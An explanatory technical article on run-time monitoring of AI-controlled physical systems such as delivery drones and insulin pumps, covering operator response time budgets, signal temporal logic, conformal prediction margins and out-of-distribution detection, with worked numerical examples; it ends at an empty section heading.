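# Run-time monitoring of AI-controlled physical systems and the people who receive the alerts

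## What does it mean to monitor an AI-controlled machine while it runs?

Run-time monitoring means using a second program to check a machine while it runs. Engineers use it for cars, drones, insulin pumps and industrial plants whose control software was partly trained on data and could not be fully verified beforehand.

A delivery drone flying in fog illustrates run-time monitoring. The drone steers by camera. A neural network marks the trees, wires and people in each image, and the rest of the software plans a path around whatever the network has marked. In fog, the camera and the network keep working, but hardly any of the network's training images looked like this, and it fails to mark a tree. Meanwhile, a separate program compares the incoming images with the training images. When the difference passes a set limit, the program sends a warning to a person some kilometres away, who can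 order the drone to stop, turn back or land.

Engineers would call the drone a *cyber-physical system*, meaning that its software senses and controls a physical process. The image network is a *learned component*, because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The program that compares images is the *run-time monitor*. The screen, with its sounds and buttons, is the *human-machine interface*, and the person using it is the *operator*. An artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes is also a cyber-physical system. According to *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026), a sensor measures glucose in the tissue fluid, an adaptive program predicts the blood glucose level 30 minutes ahead, and a pump sets the flow of insulin to match. Here the operator is usually the patient.

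The fog scenario is invented, but it resembles the running example in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a city delivery drone that has to avoid power lines, trees and other drones, not all of which its designers can anticipate. Such drones are already in service. In November 2026 an Amazon drone weighing about 83 pounds struck a power line in Michigan after a delivery and crashed into a garage (Daleo, 2026, *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident's Garage*). Federal regulators opened an investigation (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*) but had not yet established a cause, so the crash is not evidence for or against camera networks.

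### Why testing before deployment is not enough

The obvious alternative to monitoring is to test the drone until it passes and only then let it fly. This can work with conventional software, which engineers can make very reliable because they have a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and can check the program against it (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*).

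A network that recognises trees has no written specification, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a tree. That is why engineers train a network instead. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) says that developers mostly turn to machine learning where a full specification is impossible and examples have to take its place. Bensalem and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification". Taken literally, this is a little alarming, because the examples can't cover every case, and outside them the network still gives answers but there is no standard to judge them by.

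The inputs, for their part, never run out. A town offers weather, low sun, scaffolding and kites in combinations that no test team has listed. Bensalem and colleagues give a formula for a network's error rate that makes the consequence plain:

error rate = sum over all inputs x of (1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × (probability of meeting x in operation)

A test estimates this sum only for the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network errs on 1 clear frame in 10,000 and on 1 foggy frame in 20. If one frame in a thousand is foggy, the network makes about 1.5 errors per 10,000 frames. If the drone moves to a stretch of coast where one frame in ten is foggy, only the probabilities in the second bracket change, but the same network makes about 51 errors per 10,000 frames.

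Mathematical proof does not solve the problem either, because methods that prove something about a network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs can handle only limited numbers of neurons or of varying input dimensions. Coverage, the usual measure in software testing, is also less informative for neural networks. Testers of ordinary code can count how many statements their tests have executed, but a single neuron has no comparable meaning, so a high count of activated neurons may be unrelated to the property of interest. The hazard in the fog also arises without any malfunction. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this type, which come from limited performance or an incomplete specification.

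Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that design, testing and verification together still leave a gap in assurance, which they use monitors to address during operation. They acknowledge that a monitor cannot check everything, because some properties depend on the future or on physical states that no sensor measures, and others take too long to compute while the machine is moving.

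### One component or the whole machine

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, defines a monitor as something that takes in events from a system, compares them with expected behaviour and returns a verdict. It adds that some monitors return provisional verdicts ("true so far") as well as final ones. A monitor is simpler than the system it observes, so engineers can often verify the monitor even when they cannot verify the system.

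A run-time monitor can check very simple properties. Schwenger (2020), in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, starts with the rule that a reported altitude must not be negative, then considers whether two altimeters of different types agree, and ends with whether an aircraft reaches its waypoints in time. For a machine with learned components, the important distinction is between monitors of one component and monitors of the whole system.

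A component-level monitor on the drone would check only the camera network, by looking at its input images, the activity of its internal units, or its outputs. A system-level monitor would check what the drone is doing, such as its distance from obstacles and its deviation from the planned path. The two monitors can disagree. In one example from Sinha and colleagues' 2022 paper, the network fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, and in another it fails to detect a nearby tree. These are similar errors for the network, but only the missed tree is likely to make the drone crash. Zheng and colleagues point out that a series of decisions can also break a safety requirement even when each decision is plausible on its own, and a monitor confined to one component could easily report no problem at any point.

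This seems to favour the system level, and *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) calls for monitoring that covers the whole robot and how its modules interact over time. But to check the distance to a tree, a system-level monitor needs a measurement of that distance. If the only measurement comes from the camera network, any tree the network misses will also be missing from the monitor's data. Dario and colleagues describe the general difficulty, which is that a classical safety monitor relies on redundant sources of observation, and for complex vision tasks there is often no straightforward substitute for the network. The delivery drone in *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) carries a laser scanner alongside its cameras, which helps, although fog scatters laser light too. A component-level monitor does not need a second measurement. It only has to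 establish that the images no longer resemble the training data, and it may do so before a bad estimate leads to a bad flight path.

The limits of a machine's approved operating conditions also don't match the limits of its training data. An operating manual may permit a drone to fly down to a certain visibility, while the training set contains no pictures taken near that limit. The drone can then be within its approved conditions but outside its training data. Most serious designs will probably need monitors for both.

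### Six links from sensor to action

A monitor's correct verdict cannot prevent anything until a person or a machine acts on it. When a person has to respond, six things must happen in order.

1. Sensing: the instruments record something that differs when the hazard is present.
2. Verdict: the monitor computes from those recordings that the behaviour is, or soon will be, unacceptable.
3. Alert: the interface turns the verdict into a signal, such as a tone, a line of text or a flashing outline.
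4. Noticing: the operator perceives the signal and takes it as something to deal with.
5. Decision: the operator works out whether the hazard is real and which response fits it.
6. Action: the operator gives the command, and the machine receives it and starts to carry it out.

If each link works 95 times in 100, given that the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain works only about 74 times in 100. The figures are again invented, but this compounding is why a safety system with a very good detector can still be mediocre.

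The first link has failed in practice. In December 2024, two Amazon drones crashed during a test of new software because of incorrect altitude indications, according to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found no rain in the area that day, although press reports had blamed the crashes on rain affecting the sensors. A monitor that relies on the same faulty altitude reading can wrongly report that the drone is safe.

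The later links depend on the person and on what the interface provides. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the work into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring is a *signal detection task*, in which a person must tell signs of real trouble from everything else on the screen. People do it less well when those signs are hidden, late or scattered over several systems. Intervention requires the opportunity, the ability and the resources to stop or override the machine. For example, an operator may understand the fog warning and rightly decide to land, but fail at the sixth link because the interface has no "land" button.

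Designers usually leave the decision to the operator. In the industrial systems that *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) surveys, the software puts complex data in context and recommends an action, while the operator keeps the authority to evaluate and carry out the recommendation.

### The time budget

All six links take time, and the hazard sets the limit. The *time budget* T runs from the first detectable sign of a hazard to the last moment at which action still prevents harm. That last moment comes before the collision itself, since a drone needs some distance to stop. The chain can succeed only if

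t(detection) + t(transmission) + t(noticing) + t(decision) + t(action) ≤ T

Detection here covers the first two links, sensing and verdict, and transmission covers the third, the delivery of the alert.

Some invented figures for the drone in fog show how little time the operator may have. The drone is flying at 15 metres a second, and the unmarked tree is 90 metres ahead when the images begin to degrade. Stopping takes 30 metres, so the drone must start braking within 60 metres, or 4 seconds. If detection takes half a second, transmission half a second, noticing the alert 1.5 seconds, the decision 2 seconds and the command 1 second, the total is 5.5 seconds, and the drone hits the tree even though the operator has made no mistakes. At 8 metres a second, the drone needs only roughly 9 metres to stop, which leaves about 10 seconds, enough time to respond. The speed limit in poor visibility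 is therefore part of the monitoring design, even if a different team sets it.

A monitor that waits for several bad frames in a row will raise fewer false alarms than one that reacts to the first, but each frame it waits for leaves the operator less time to respond. Sinha and colleagues (2022) leave open how many consecutive missed detections a drone can tolerate before it fails, but they warn that at high speed a single one can make avoidance impossible. Explaining a fault to the operator also takes time. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (2025) describes a design in which a familiar type of fault typically leads to a brief confirmation, while a new type leads to a longer dialogue between the software and the operator. That extra time may be acceptable for a slow vehicle but make the response too slow for a fast one.

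A police drone crash in Nottinghamshire on 1 June 2026 provides real figures for the inequality. UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the official investigation. The drone was about 380 feet up and 355 metres from its pilot when the controller displayed a warning to land and check the motor arms. The pilot began to bring it back. Nine seconds after the first warning, the controller reported a propulsion fault and displayed an instruction to make a forced landing. The drone then spun out of control and fell onto a residential road, without hurting anyone. To cover 355 metres in nine seconds, it would have had to average about 140 kilometres an hour. The cause was an unsecured folding arm and did not involve a learned component, but the inequality applies whatever the cause. The pilot noticed the warning, decided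 what to do and began to act within nine seconds, but flying the drone back needed more time than that. There had been a better opportunity to prevent the crash before take-off, but the operator's checklist did not require a check of the arm locks.

When the sum on the left exceeds T, handing over to a human is not safe, and the machine needs an automatic fallback, a simpler trusted behaviour that starts without waiting for anyone. Designers have sometimes assumed that a handover is always safe, which Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) call naive in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*.

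### Three kinds of operator

How large each term is depends a good deal on what the operator was doing before the alert.

The driver of a partly automated car is a *continuous supervisor*, who oversees one machine and is supposed to watch the road the whole time. Such a driver already knows the situation when an alert sounds and may notice a hazard that the monitor has missed. The arrangement depends on sustained attention, which people find hard to give to a machine that rarely needs help.

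In a control room, one person is a *supervisor of many machines*, or of many parts of a plant. The operator sees summaries, so noticing a problem includes finding out which machine is in trouble. If two alerts arrive together, time spent on the first reduces the time left for the second. Drone delivery could come to work this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule for flights beyond the operator's line of sight, and its *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes "flight coordinators" who would oversee operations directly and intervene if necessary, without needing a pilot certificate. Drone companies objected that coordinators would issue high-level commands through automated systems and could not fly the aircraft by hand, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports. For the foggy drone, this would limit the last link to commands such as "land" or "return", and the coordinator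 could not steer it around the tree. The final rule went to regulatory review on 10 July, and the agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

The *on-call assistant* sees a machine only when it sends a request. A driverless car that has stopped in front of an unusual roadblock might send pictures to a remote centre, where somebody advises it on a way round without driving it. This person has to build up an understanding of the scene from nothing before deciding, so the decision term is long. A hazard that the monitor misses is more worrying, because the machine sends no request and nobody is looking. The on-call assistant therefore offers almost no protection against the monitor's misses, whereas a continuous supervisor offers some, so a company that moves from continuous supervision to on-call assistance needs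 a better monitor than it had before.

A monitor can also check the operator. The survey of human-centred industry covers sensors that track workers as well as machines, and *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) considers fatigue, which a system might estimate from heart rate. Such data are sensitive, and the paper treats privacy as part of the design problem. A system could use the fatigue estimate in the inequality. If the person at the screen is tired, noticing will take longer, and the drone could slow down to allow for the delay.

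## How does a monitor check behaviour against written rules?

People can write a rule for how far a drone should stay from a tree, even though nobody can write one for which pixels make a tree. A pilot immediately understands "keep at least 5 metres from obstacles", but a monitor can check this rule only if it also specifies which measurement to use and over what period it applies.

Engineers often state both in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a notation for rules about measurements that change over time. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) credits STL to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic.

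### Rules with time limits

The smallest part of an STL rule is a *predicate*, a condition on the measurements at a single moment, such as "distance ≥ 5 m". Temporal operators extend the condition over a period, counted from the moment when the check begins:

- always[0, 3 s] (distance ≥ 5 m): at every moment of the next 3 seconds, the drone is at least 5 metres from any obstacle.
- eventually[0, 60 s] (height ≤ 0.1 m): at some moment in the next minute, the drone is on the ground.
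- (speed ≤ 2 m/s) until[0, 30 s] (height ≤ 0.1 m): the drone lands within 30 seconds and flies slowly until it does.

Rules can also contain "and", "or", "not" and "if", and one operator can be nested inside another. Lindemann and colleagues use a nested rule for a simulated car. Whenever the car strays too far from the middle of the lane, it must return close to the middle within 5 seconds and then stay there for at least 5 seconds.

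The choice of operator affects how soon the monitor can reach a verdict. The monitor can refute "always" after a single reading of 4 metres, but can confirm it only when the 3 seconds are over. It can confirm "eventually" as soon as one reading meets the condition, but can refute it only at the end. For the nested lane rule, the monitor may need ten seconds of recording after the car strays, and the car could have left the road by then.

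Checking some rules can also take more memory than a small on-board computer has. To check that every request receives an answer within one second, a monitor must store the arrival time of each open request, and there is no limit on how many may arrive. Schwenger describes a rule language, RTLola, that excludes such rules so that the monitor can never run out of memory. This restriction makes some checks less precise. Suppose a barometer must deliver 9 to 11 readings a second, and an RTLola monitor counts them once a second. If 3 readings arrive in the first half of one second and 7 in the second half, then 7 and 3 in the halves of the next second, both counts are 10. The monitor therefore raises no alarm, even though 14 readings arrived in the one-second span from the middle of the first second to the middle of the next.

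### Robustness as a margin

A yes-or-no verdict on whether a rule was met can depend on very small differences. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ma, Stankovic and colleagues, 2020) counted how many ten-hour stretches of air-quality data from one location satisfied the rule that the pollution index always stays below a limit. With a limit of 50, 2,807 stretches passed. Raising the limit to 51 let another 88 pass. No forecast of air quality is accurate to one point on the index, so a monitor that relies on forecasts would get some of those 88 verdicts right only by luck.

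*Robustness* replaces the yes or no with a signed margin. The monitor first turns each predicate into a subtraction, so "distance ≥ 5 m" becomes distance − 5. It then takes the smallest value in the period for "always" and the largest for "eventually". For "and" it takes the smaller of two values, for "or" it takes the larger, and for "not" it reverses the sign. The behaviour satisfies the rule if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

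Suppose the rule is "always keep at least 5 metres from obstacles" and the drone measures distances of 12, 9, 6.5 and 5.8 metres. The margins are 7, 4, 1.5 and 0.8 metres. The robustness is the smallest margin, 0.8 metres. If the last distance had been 4.6 metres, the robustness would have been −0.4 metres.

The robustness score is easy to understand when the rule concerns a single quantity. If a rule joins a distance and a speed with "and", the monitor compares metres with metres per second and takes the smaller number, which means little unless someone has put both on a common scale. The score for an "always" rule also depends only on the worst moment, so a drone that comes within 4.6 metres for an instant gets the same score as one that hovers there for a minute.

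### Checking a forecast

The robustness of 0.8 metres covers only the trajectory recorded so far. The drone in the example is still getting closer, and by the time the robustness turns negative, it has already broken the rule. In *predictive monitoring*, the monitor forecasts the next part of the trajectory, adds it to the recorded part and computes the robustness of the whole. It can then warn the operator while some of the time budget remains.

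Lindemann and colleagues make the forecasts with LSTMs, neural networks designed for sequences. The network forecasts only positions or altitudes, and the monitor checks those forecasts against the rule, so engineers can change the rule without retraining the network. But the monitor now contains a learned component that, like the AI controller it monitors, nobody can fully verify. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method for bounding forecast errors, lets engineers use the forecasts without assuming they are accurate. The calculation has four steps.

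1. Engineers collect K calibration runs that they did not use to train the forecaster.
2. For each run they compute an error, the forecast robustness minus the actual robustness. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. They choose an acceptable failure probability δ, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one ranked p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the safety margin C.
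4. In operation, the monitor subtracts C from the forecast robustness and raises an alarm if the result is zero or less.

The rank p follows from a counting argument. The new run's error is not yet known, but if the run is of the same kind as the K calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any place in the order of all K+1 errors. The chance that it is among the p smallest, and so no larger than C, is therefore p/(K+1). Ties do not weaken this guarantee. To make the chance at least 1−δ, p must be at least (K+1)(1−δ), and rounding up to a whole number gives the formula.

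With K = 99 and δ = 0.05, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 0.6 metres. If the forecast robustness is 0.8 metres, subtracting this margin leaves 0.2, and the monitor raises no alarm. If it is 0.4 metres, the result is −0.2 and the alarm sounds. The drone is still forecast to stay 5.4 metres away, which would not violate the rule, but the monitor can't rule out a violation at the chosen confidence.

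With too few runs, the rank p is larger than K, so no error has that rank and the margin is infinite. For δ = 0.05, a finite margin requires at least 19 runs.

### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is a share of all runs, not just the dangerous ones. Suppose the drone would come too close to something in 2 runs out of 100. A monitor that missed both would still meet its guarantee, which allows misses in up to 5. The guarantee is useful for rare hazards only if δ is well below the frequency of the hazard. A δ of 0.001 needs at least 999 calibration runs.

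The guarantee is also an average over conditions, which statisticians call marginal coverage. If 5% of runs take place in fog, the margin could be large enough in 98% of clear runs but only 38% of foggy ones, and the average would still be 95%. The drone would then be poorly protected in fog, where it needs protection. The guarantee applies to one check at one chosen moment, so if the monitor repeats the check ten times during a flight, the chance that at least one margin is too small can be much higher than 5%.

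There is no limit on false alarms. Large forecasting errors produce a large margin, so the monitor flags a lot of harmless flying. Such a monitor is statistically valid but may be useless to the person who has to answer its alarms.

The test results of Lindemann and colleagues were close to what the theory predicts. They simulated an F-16 fighter under the rule that it must not drop below 750 metres in the next two seconds, with 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05. The error was within the margin in 96 of 100 test runs. They also simulated a car on a long left turn, with two controllers, two rules and only 200 calibration runs per controller. The error was then within the margin in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs, and chance could easily explain the 92. In 4 of the 400 checks on the car, the monitor passed a run that went on to break the rule.

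The paper also tests an indirect method, which puts a margin around each forecast position and then assumes the worst position inside it. An operator might prefer this method because it shows which part of a rule might be broken and when. But it must divide δ among all the forecast steps. For the F-16's 200 steps, each step gets 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, and the estimates were more pessimistic than the direct method's. There were too few runs to test the indirect method on the car.

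### When conditions change

The counting argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the calibration runs and the new run would not change the probabilities. Independent runs under the same mix of conditions satisfy this. If engineers calibrate the drone in clear weather and then fly it in fog, the new error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the list. It will probably be near the top, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Statisticians call such a change in conditions a *distribution shift*.

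Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, a follow-up with Lindemann among its authors, keep the guarantee by choosing a larger margin. They assume that someone can state an upper limit ε on the shift. One way to measure the shift is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to the same event. If ε is 0.03, an event with a probability of 98% during calibration still has at least 95% in operation. The engineers should therefore aim for 98%, and the rank becomes

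p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ+ε)⌉

With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, they now take the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. If that error is 0.9 metres, the forecast of 0.8 metres, which was acceptable before, now raises an alarm.

Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on one simulated F-16 flight. They added random noise to the altitude, with slightly more noise in the test runs than in the calibration runs, and repeated the experiment 50 times with a coverage target of 80%. When they applied the margin directly to robustness, only the corrected version met the target.

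The method's weakness is that it needs ε, the limit on the shift, beforehand, and a developer who has never flown in the new conditions has little basis for choosing one. In their experiments, the researchers estimated the shift from runs under both the old and the new conditions, and they acknowledge that in practice ε is more of a tuning parameter. There is also little room for error, because no finite margin exists once ε is as large as δ. In another of their simulations, a robot arm picks up a box and carries it past a human inspector. Moving the range of starting positions by one centimetre along each horizontal axis gave an estimated shift of 0.051. That was acceptable with their δ of 0.2 but would have been too much with a δ of 0.05, and fog is presumably a bigger change than a one-centimetre move.

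### Forecasts as ranges

A monitor from Lu Feng's group at the University of Virginia checks a range of forecast values at each future moment, instead of adding a margin to a single forecast. To obtain the ranges, the group runs the forecasting network many times with random connections switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Under *signal temporal logic with uncertainty* (STL-U), a rule is strongly satisfied if every trajectory inside the ranges satisfies it, and weakly satisfied if at least one does.

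These ranges lack the guarantee of conformal prediction. In Ma and colleagues' formula, a "95%" range narrows as the number of repeated runs increases, so it describes uncertainty about the average forecast and may not contain 95% of real outcomes. To compensate, the researchers choose the network settings whose ranges give the most accurate verdicts on past data.

They tested the monitor in a simulated city based on New York traffic data, with ten services, such as traffic control, parking and emergency response, and 390 rules on matters like noise and air quality. When a service asked to do something, for instance to send cars past a school to relieve congestion, the monitor forecast the consequences and checked them against the rules. The control centre then approved the request or looked for an alternative. The researchers compared 30 simulated days without a monitor, with an ordinary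 STL monitor on single forecasts, and with the STL-U monitor. Feng (2025), in *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the results to more decimal places:

| | No monitor | STL monitor | STL-U monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found in forecasts | none checked | 267 | 189 |
| Air quality index (lower is better) | 67.91 | 57.22 | 43.65 |
| Noise (decibels) | 73.32 | 49.27 | 48.21 |
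| Emergency vehicles' waiting time (s) | 20.32 | 14.87 | 10.65 |
| Vehicles waiting | 22 | 18 | 15 |
| Pedestrians' waiting time (s) | 190.2 | 148.9 | 121.1 |
| Vehicles' waiting time (s) | 112.12 | 89.77 | 80.31 |

Either monitor was much better than none. The ordinary monitor achieved nearly all of the improvement in noise, while the ranges substantially improved air quality and emergency waiting times further. Ma and colleagues attribute the fall from 267 to 189 violations to there being fewer spurious ones. This is plausible, but a monitor that missed more real violations would also report fewer. The comparison has one figure per condition and no measure of variation between runs, so I would not put much weight on the smaller differences. Checking 130,000 forecasts took about 281 seconds, or some 2 milliseconds each, so speed is not a problem.

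### Glucose forecasts and insulin

The group's later paper, *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), adds robustness to the ranges by computing an interval from the worst-case margin to the best-case margin. Suppose blood glucose must always stay above 70 mg/dL, and the forecast is between 60 and 80 at one moment and between 40 and 65 at a later one. Relative to 70, the margins are −10 to +10 and then −30 to −5. "Always" takes the smaller value at each end, which gives −30 to −5, so the patient's glucose falls too low even in the best case.

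The controller's response depends on the size of the margin, which a yes-or-no verdict would not provide. If the worst case is more than 20 below the limit, the controller stops the steady background flow of insulin. If the shortfall is smaller, it reduces the flow to 80%. If the forecast is for high glucose, it increases the flow by 20% or 50%.

The researchers used 30 virtual patients in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for pre-clinical experiments. They first compared the new monitor with an ordinary one that checked only the average forecast. With the new monitor, the average warning before a hazard for adults rose from 1.2 minutes, which is too short to be useful, to 23.0 minutes, which is enough time to eat something. The average rose from 9.2 to 23.1 minutes for adolescents and from 10.6 to 18.7 minutes for children.

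Some of the extra time comes from caution, since a monitor that reacts to the worst case reacts sooner. Whether the caution was worthwhile depends on accuracy, which the researchers measured with the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed violations. It rose from 0.54 to 0.93 for adults and from 0.88 to 0.90 for children, but fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for adolescents. Dong and colleagues suggest that the adolescents' more variable glucose made forecasting harder.

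The monitor then adjusted the insulin for seven simulated days. The share of time in the healthy range rose from 90.9% to 96.3% for adults, from 80.9% to 85.2% for adolescents and from 63.6% to 74.8% for children. The average number of hazards fell in all three groups, but the fall was statistically significant only for adults, and each group had just ten patients. The new controller could also give mealtime insulin before the meal, while the standard one gave it at the meal. Earlier doses are known to help, so the monitor may not have caused all of the improvement.

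### Monitors learned as Markov models

The checks described so far assume that measurements give the system's state. But a monitor for an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles nearby receives only camera detections of the vehicles, and has to infer where they are and what they will do next. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce monitors based on a *hidden Markov model*. Such a model contains a list of possible states, the probability of moving from each state to the next, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The monitor uses the readings so far to calculate how likely each hidden state is, then uses those probabilities to calculate the risk that the system will break the rule within a set number of steps. It raises an alarm if the risk exceeds a threshold.

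The transition probabilities come from a limited number of simulation runs, which cannot determine them exactly. The researchers therefore learn an interval for each probability, and the monitor uses whichever values in the intervals give the highest risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a truck waiting beside the runway has a probability between 0.02 and 0.10 of moving onto it in the next step. The monitor assumes 0.10, which is above its threshold of 0.05, so it raises an alarm. If further simulations narrow the interval to between 0.03 and 0.04, the monitor raises no alarm for the same truck. The learning procedure collects more data where the model's verdicts are still uncertain.

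If the true probabilities are inside the intervals, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor that uses the exact probabilities. Skurka and colleagues report that their monitors were safer and more accurate than monitors trained directly on the same amount of data without a model. But engineers must list the states and possible transitions in advance. If they leave out "truck reverses onto the runway", the monitor gives it zero probability. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong about a particular landing, because it also receives only the sensor readings.

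### Missing rules and missing obstacles

A monitor checks only what somebody has written down. The 5-metre rule allows a drone to hover for an hour 6 metres from a bedroom window. In the car simulation by Lindemann and colleagues, one lane-keeping rule starts after ten seconds of driving, so a car can leave the road in the ninth second without violating it. A robot can also satisfy a rule of the form "if near a person, move slowly" by never going near anyone. In the robot-arm simulation, Zhao and colleagues therefore added a requirement that the arm must at some point bring the box close to the inspector.

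A rule can also differ from what its author meant. Schwenger recommends testing rules on recorded or simulated runs. Developers mark the moments when they expect an alarm, run the monitor and compare its alarms with their marks. Mismatches usually come from an error in the rule or from two people who understood the requirement differently. These tests are worth the small effort, but they can't reveal a missing rule for a situation that never occurs in the runs.

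Perception errors are a more serious problem. Zheng and colleagues warn that they carry over into the list of objects and positions that such rules depend on. If the drone's camera network misses a tree 2 metres away, and the nearest obstacle it has marked is 30 metres away, the monitor computes a robustness of 25 metres.

Conformal prediction does not necessarily account for perception errors. Its margin comes from the difference between forecast and actual robustness in the calibration runs. If the "actual" distances come from the same camera network, a tree that the network fails to mark is missing from both values, and the measured error can be close to zero. To include perception errors in the margin, engineers need an independent record of where the obstacles were, such as one from a simulator or laser scanner. If they use a simulator, its fog may not resemble real fog, which brings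 back the problem of distribution shift.

Zheng and colleagues propose that a perception component should report "unknown" when its inputs are outside the conditions it was built for, so that later checks do not treat a guess as a fact. A rule checker could then avoid confirming a safe distance in fog. But a network can miss an object, such as a tree, without giving any sign of the error, so a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs has to supply the "unknown".

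## How does a monitor notice that a learned component is unreliable?

While a drone is flying, its monitor has no list of the objects that the camera's neural network has missed, so it has to look for indirect signs of an error. It can check whether the input resembles the training data, whether slightly different versions of the network agree, whether the output fits other measurements, or whether the drone is behaving as it did before earlier failures.

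### Distance from the training data

Engineers call an input unlike the training data *out-of-distribution*. A monitor can detect such inputs with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained on clear-weather pictures should rebuild a clear picture well and a foggy one badly. The monitor subtracts the rebuilt image from the original, squares the differences and adds them up to get the anomaly score.

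A score such as 340 can't be interpreted by itself, so Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, compares it with the scores of ordinary images set aside for calibration, as in conformal prediction. The result is a *p-value*, the share of calibration images that score at least as high. If 20 of 1,000 calibration images score 340 or more, the p-value is 0.02.

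He reports a test on airport pictures from Boeing. The training images showed only aircraft and ground vehicles, and pictures of people served as the unfamiliar class. The test set had 3,249 familiar and 1,135 unfamiliar images. This version passed the rebuilt images to a second network, trained to map ordinary images close to a single point, and scored each image by how far from that point it landed. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) was about 0.85, which means the monitor scores a random unfamiliar picture higher than a random familiar one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

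Autoencoders rebuild fine detail poorly even in ordinary images, so a gravel path could produce a higher reconstruction error than thin fog. Koutsoukos multiplies the error at each pixel by that pixel's influence on the main network's output, so that irrelevant texture counts for less. This is sensible, but if the main network fails to detect a tree, the tree's pixels may have had little influence, and the weighting could then hide the one object that matters.

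The monitor can also measure how far the main network's internal behaviour has moved from what was seen in training. *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* (Lukina, 2023) describes a 2020 method that summarised a network's internal behaviour during training and flagged later departures from it. Several newer detectors for robots work similarly.

### Adding up evidence over several frames

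About 5% of ordinary frames have a p-value of 0.05 or less, simply because of how the p-value is defined. A monitor that checks four frames a second and raises an alarm at every such frame would raise about 12 false alarms a minute. Koutsoukos's detector accumulates evidence instead:

1. It computes the p-value p of the new frame.
2. It converts p into an evidence value, M = ∫₀¹ ε p^(ε−1) dε. Small p-values give large M. On ordinary frames M averages 1, though most frames give less.
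3. It updates a running total, S = max(0, previous S + M − δ). The constant δ pulls the total back towards zero while the images are ordinary.
4. It raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold τ, then resets S to zero.

The full method rebuilds each frame several times, combines the p-values of all the copies and adds the evidence one frame late. The example below uses one copy per frame and adds its evidence immediately. The p-values are invented, δ is 1.5 and τ is 4. The table leaves out the reset so that the total remains visible.

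| Frame | Image | p-value | Evidence M | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | clear | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 3 | glint of sunlight | 0.01 | 4.45 | 2.95 |
| 4 | clear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 2.23 |
| 5 | clear | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.37 |
| 6 | first fog | 0.05 | 1.78 | 1.65 |
| 7 | fog | 0.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| 8 | fog | 0.02 | 2.95 | 4.55 (alarm) |
| 9 | thicker fog | 0.01 | 4.45 | 7.50 |

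A monitor that reacts to any p-value of 0.05 or less would have raised a false alarm at the glint in frame 3 and a correct one for the fog in frame 6. The accumulating detector raises no alarm at the glint but doesn't report the fog until frame 8. At four frames a second, that is half a second later, and a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 7.5 metres in that time. Raising τ to 7 would delay the alarm to frame 9, and lowering it to 2.5 would bring back the false alarm.

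A real threshold would have to be much higher than 4. About 7 in 1,000 ordinary frames are each unusual enough to push the total from zero past 4, which at this frame rate means more than one false alarm a minute.

Neighbouring frames also resemble each other, so the detector counts the glint three times if it lasts for three frames. Koutsoukos points out that in such a sequence the evidence can keep growing even when every image is ordinary. In a version that combines successive frames, he limits the calculation to a short sliding window. He also assumes that images arrive much faster than the scene changes, which suits a hovering drone better than a fast one.

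### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

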